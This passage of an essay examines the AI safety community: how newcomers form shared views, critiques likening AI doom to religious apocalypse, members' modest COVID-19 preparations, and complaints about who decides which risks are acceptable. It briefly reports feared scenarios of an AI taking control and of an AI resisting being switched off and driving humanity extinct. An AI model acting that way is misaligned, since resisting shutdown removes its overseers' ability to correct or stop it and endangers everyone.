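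The remedy for that is to fund work that might reach the opposite conclusion. Refusing to read the existing papers would only discard good evidence along with bad.

### How newcomers learn what to worry about

Donors only partly explain shared opinions. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask how people in AI safety form a community and decide what counts as knowledge. They examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community influences companies, journalists and governments.

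Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A newcomer can find friends, career advice, forecasts and prize money in the same circle, then help produce the material that attracts the next newcomer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and says it also found a risk of an intellectual monoculture.

Some figures support this picture. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 respondents listed what had influenced them most. Of these, 25 percent listed university groups, 20 percent listed 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, 12 percent listed effective altruism conferences and 11 percent listed Yudkowsky's writing. People who learned about AI from the same few sources did not form their views fully independently, so their agreement should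 count for less than the same agreement among strangers. But no more than a quarter of respondents listed any single influence.

A close study of one community can show how its ideas spread, but not whether the ideas are wrong or the community is unusually closed. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded rival groups, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on harms that AI already causes. Those researchers have their own conferences, funders and friendships. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as silos, which suggests that they have little contact.

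The AI safety community also has more disagreement than the word "monoculture" implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about what they expect from AI and what the field should do. Most described some version of an AI taking control, but others doubted the assumptions behind that scenario or worried more about inequality and the gradual loss of human influence. Some said insularity was one of the field's mistakes. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

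FTX's charitable fund gave a lot of money to these causes in 2022, then dissolved when the company collapsed. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, so its members' beliefs can't have depended on that one donor.

### Doom as a secular religion

Torres calls longtermism a secular religion that worships "future value". Other critics find religious patterns in the fear of AI itself. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a story with six stages that appears in many predictions of the end of the world:

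| Stage | Version about AI |
|---|---|
| A corrupt world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| A prophecy | Superintelligence is coming |
| A time of trials | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
| A threat to everyone | The AI does not share human values |
| A rescue | Researchers learn how to align it |
| Paradise | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot concludes that the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot compares Jewish and Christian texts with writing by people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but did no interviews or fieldwork, so the resemblance is between stories, not between how believers and AI researchers live.

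The pattern is too general to separate false alarms from true ones. It also fits a real danger, the thinning of the ozone layer. Industry had polluted the air, scientists warned of disaster, skin cancer was expected to become more common, and governments agreed on a treaty that let the ozone recover. Thelot's own secular example is a story in which scientists deflect an asteroid at the last moment, and large asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth.

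Thelot also points to a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date without evidence. But predictions that everyone would die could only appear on it as failures, because no one would survive to record a correct one.

The comparison fits some people better than others. Thelot writes that in both kinds of story the cataclysm is inevitable and must happen before paradise can arrive. Nate Soares, who no longer saves for retirement, thinks extinction is likely but not inevitable, and he works to prevent it. If it happens, he expects nobody to reach paradise, including the people who warned of it. An executive who expects AI to cause some years of turmoil and then make everyone immortal is much closer to Thelot's pattern.

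Brennan replies to Torres that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and is "all for religion" if a community that works towards a better future counts as one. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own language to Christian debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If religious roots discredited ideas, they would discredit the critics' ideas too.

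The religious comparison is more useful as a warning about behaviour. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told the publication Transformer that academics used to be as wary of the AI safety community as of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Young people who live with, date and work for fellow believers will find it hard to change their minds, whatever they believe.

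### What members do about their own safety

The little evidence available suggests that members of these communities aren't keen preppers, which we would expect them to be if they were mainly interested in saving themselves. An informal poll found rationalists less likely than other people to own a fireproof document box, one of the cheapest precautions. The poll gives no sign that they are preparing in secret, but it is weak evidence, since people chose whether to answer, and rationalists may simply be younger and more likely to rent than the people they were compared with. It also doesn't show whether the community's billionaires are preparing.

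Many members also think a bunker would be useless against the danger they fear most, which Brennan describes as an AI that resists being switched off and may drive humanity extinct to prevent it. A person who expects that has a strong selfish reason to make AI safe and almost none to buy a bunker. Nobody has counted how many members hold this view, and it doesn't apply to members who worry more about pandemics. The Nauru memo, for instance, set out a plan for a disaster that some people would survive.

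COVID-19 offers a better test, because household supplies were useful during it. On 27 February Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist who writes the blog Putanumonit, published *Seeing the Smoke* (2020). The title refers to experiments in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others seemed calm. Falkovich thought most people were ignoring the virus for the same reason, and gave his readers "permission" to prepare. He estimated that a month of dry food and some disinfectant wipes would cost $100.

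His own preparations were modest. He had sold 10 percent of his shares, stocked a month of necessities so that he could work from home, and put off booking flights for a trip in April. One reader in Australia wrote that the post had persuaded them to stock up weeks before most of the country did.

Others in the same circles gave similar advice. Spencer Greenberg, who runs a website about decision-making, had drafted a guide two days earlier. In *Coronavirus* (2020), he told readers that the CDC, the US public health agency, was not yet recommending specific steps to prepare for widespread outbreaks. On 2 March, Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020) recommended Falkovich's post but warned against overdoing it. Taps and electricity had kept working in Wuhan, so most people probably didn't need stored water or a generator.

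The post is limited evidence of the community's good judgement. Falkovich was ahead of most households, but the New York Times had already reported on 2 February that the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic. By the time he wrote, respirators had sold out or cost four times the usual price, and more buyers could only make that worse. People also remember the post because it turned out to be right, whereas a fair test of the community's judgement would include the alarms that came to nothing.

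As evidence about motives, though, the episode counts against the picture of people who hide their supplies and abandon others. Some members bought beans and told everyone else to do the same. Falkovich published his advice for anyone to read, at some risk of looking foolish. The top comment on the LessWrong copy called the outbreak partly "a test run" for an existential risk.

### Whose risks, who decides and who is saved

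Three of the critics' complaints survive these replies, and none of them needs a donor with a bunker.

The first criticism is about which risks the field counts. Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much climate change adds to the total risk, including through its effects on other dangers, rather than whether it alone could kill everyone. Suppose that failed harvests and migration raised the chance of a nuclear war this century from 10 to 12 percent. Climate change would then be responsible for a sixth of the danger from nuclear war, even if the heat itself could never cause extinction. A researcher who ranks hazards one at a time would miss that, and so would a donor who relies on the ranking, however exposed he is to climate change himself.

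Better research would do less to answer the complaint about who decides. Bostrom has explored whether preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance of the whole population. Cremer and Kemp point out that some people would welcome this while others would be appalled, and that no calculation can settle the matter without a value judgement. They recommend letting citizens deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

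An obvious objection is that in February 2020 a panel of ordinary citizens might well have voted to do nothing about the virus. But its members would have been wrong about how fast the disease was spreading, which is a question for experts. Whether to close schools to slow the disease depends partly on what people value, and experts have no special authority over that. The same division could apply to AI. Researchers can estimate the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, but neither they nor the company's executives have an obvious right to decide that everyone else should accept that risk.

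Thelot asks, "Who gets to be saved?", and anyone who plans a refuge has to answer that question. Landemore's definition of an elite suggests one approach, choosing the occupants by lottery. A hundred people chosen purely at random might not include a doctor or a farmer, so the planners could reserve places for essential skills and draw names for each skill from many countries. But strangers may cooperate less well underground than people who already know and trust one another. A refuge for members of one movement might avoid that problem, but its planners could hardly ask the rest of the world to pay for it.
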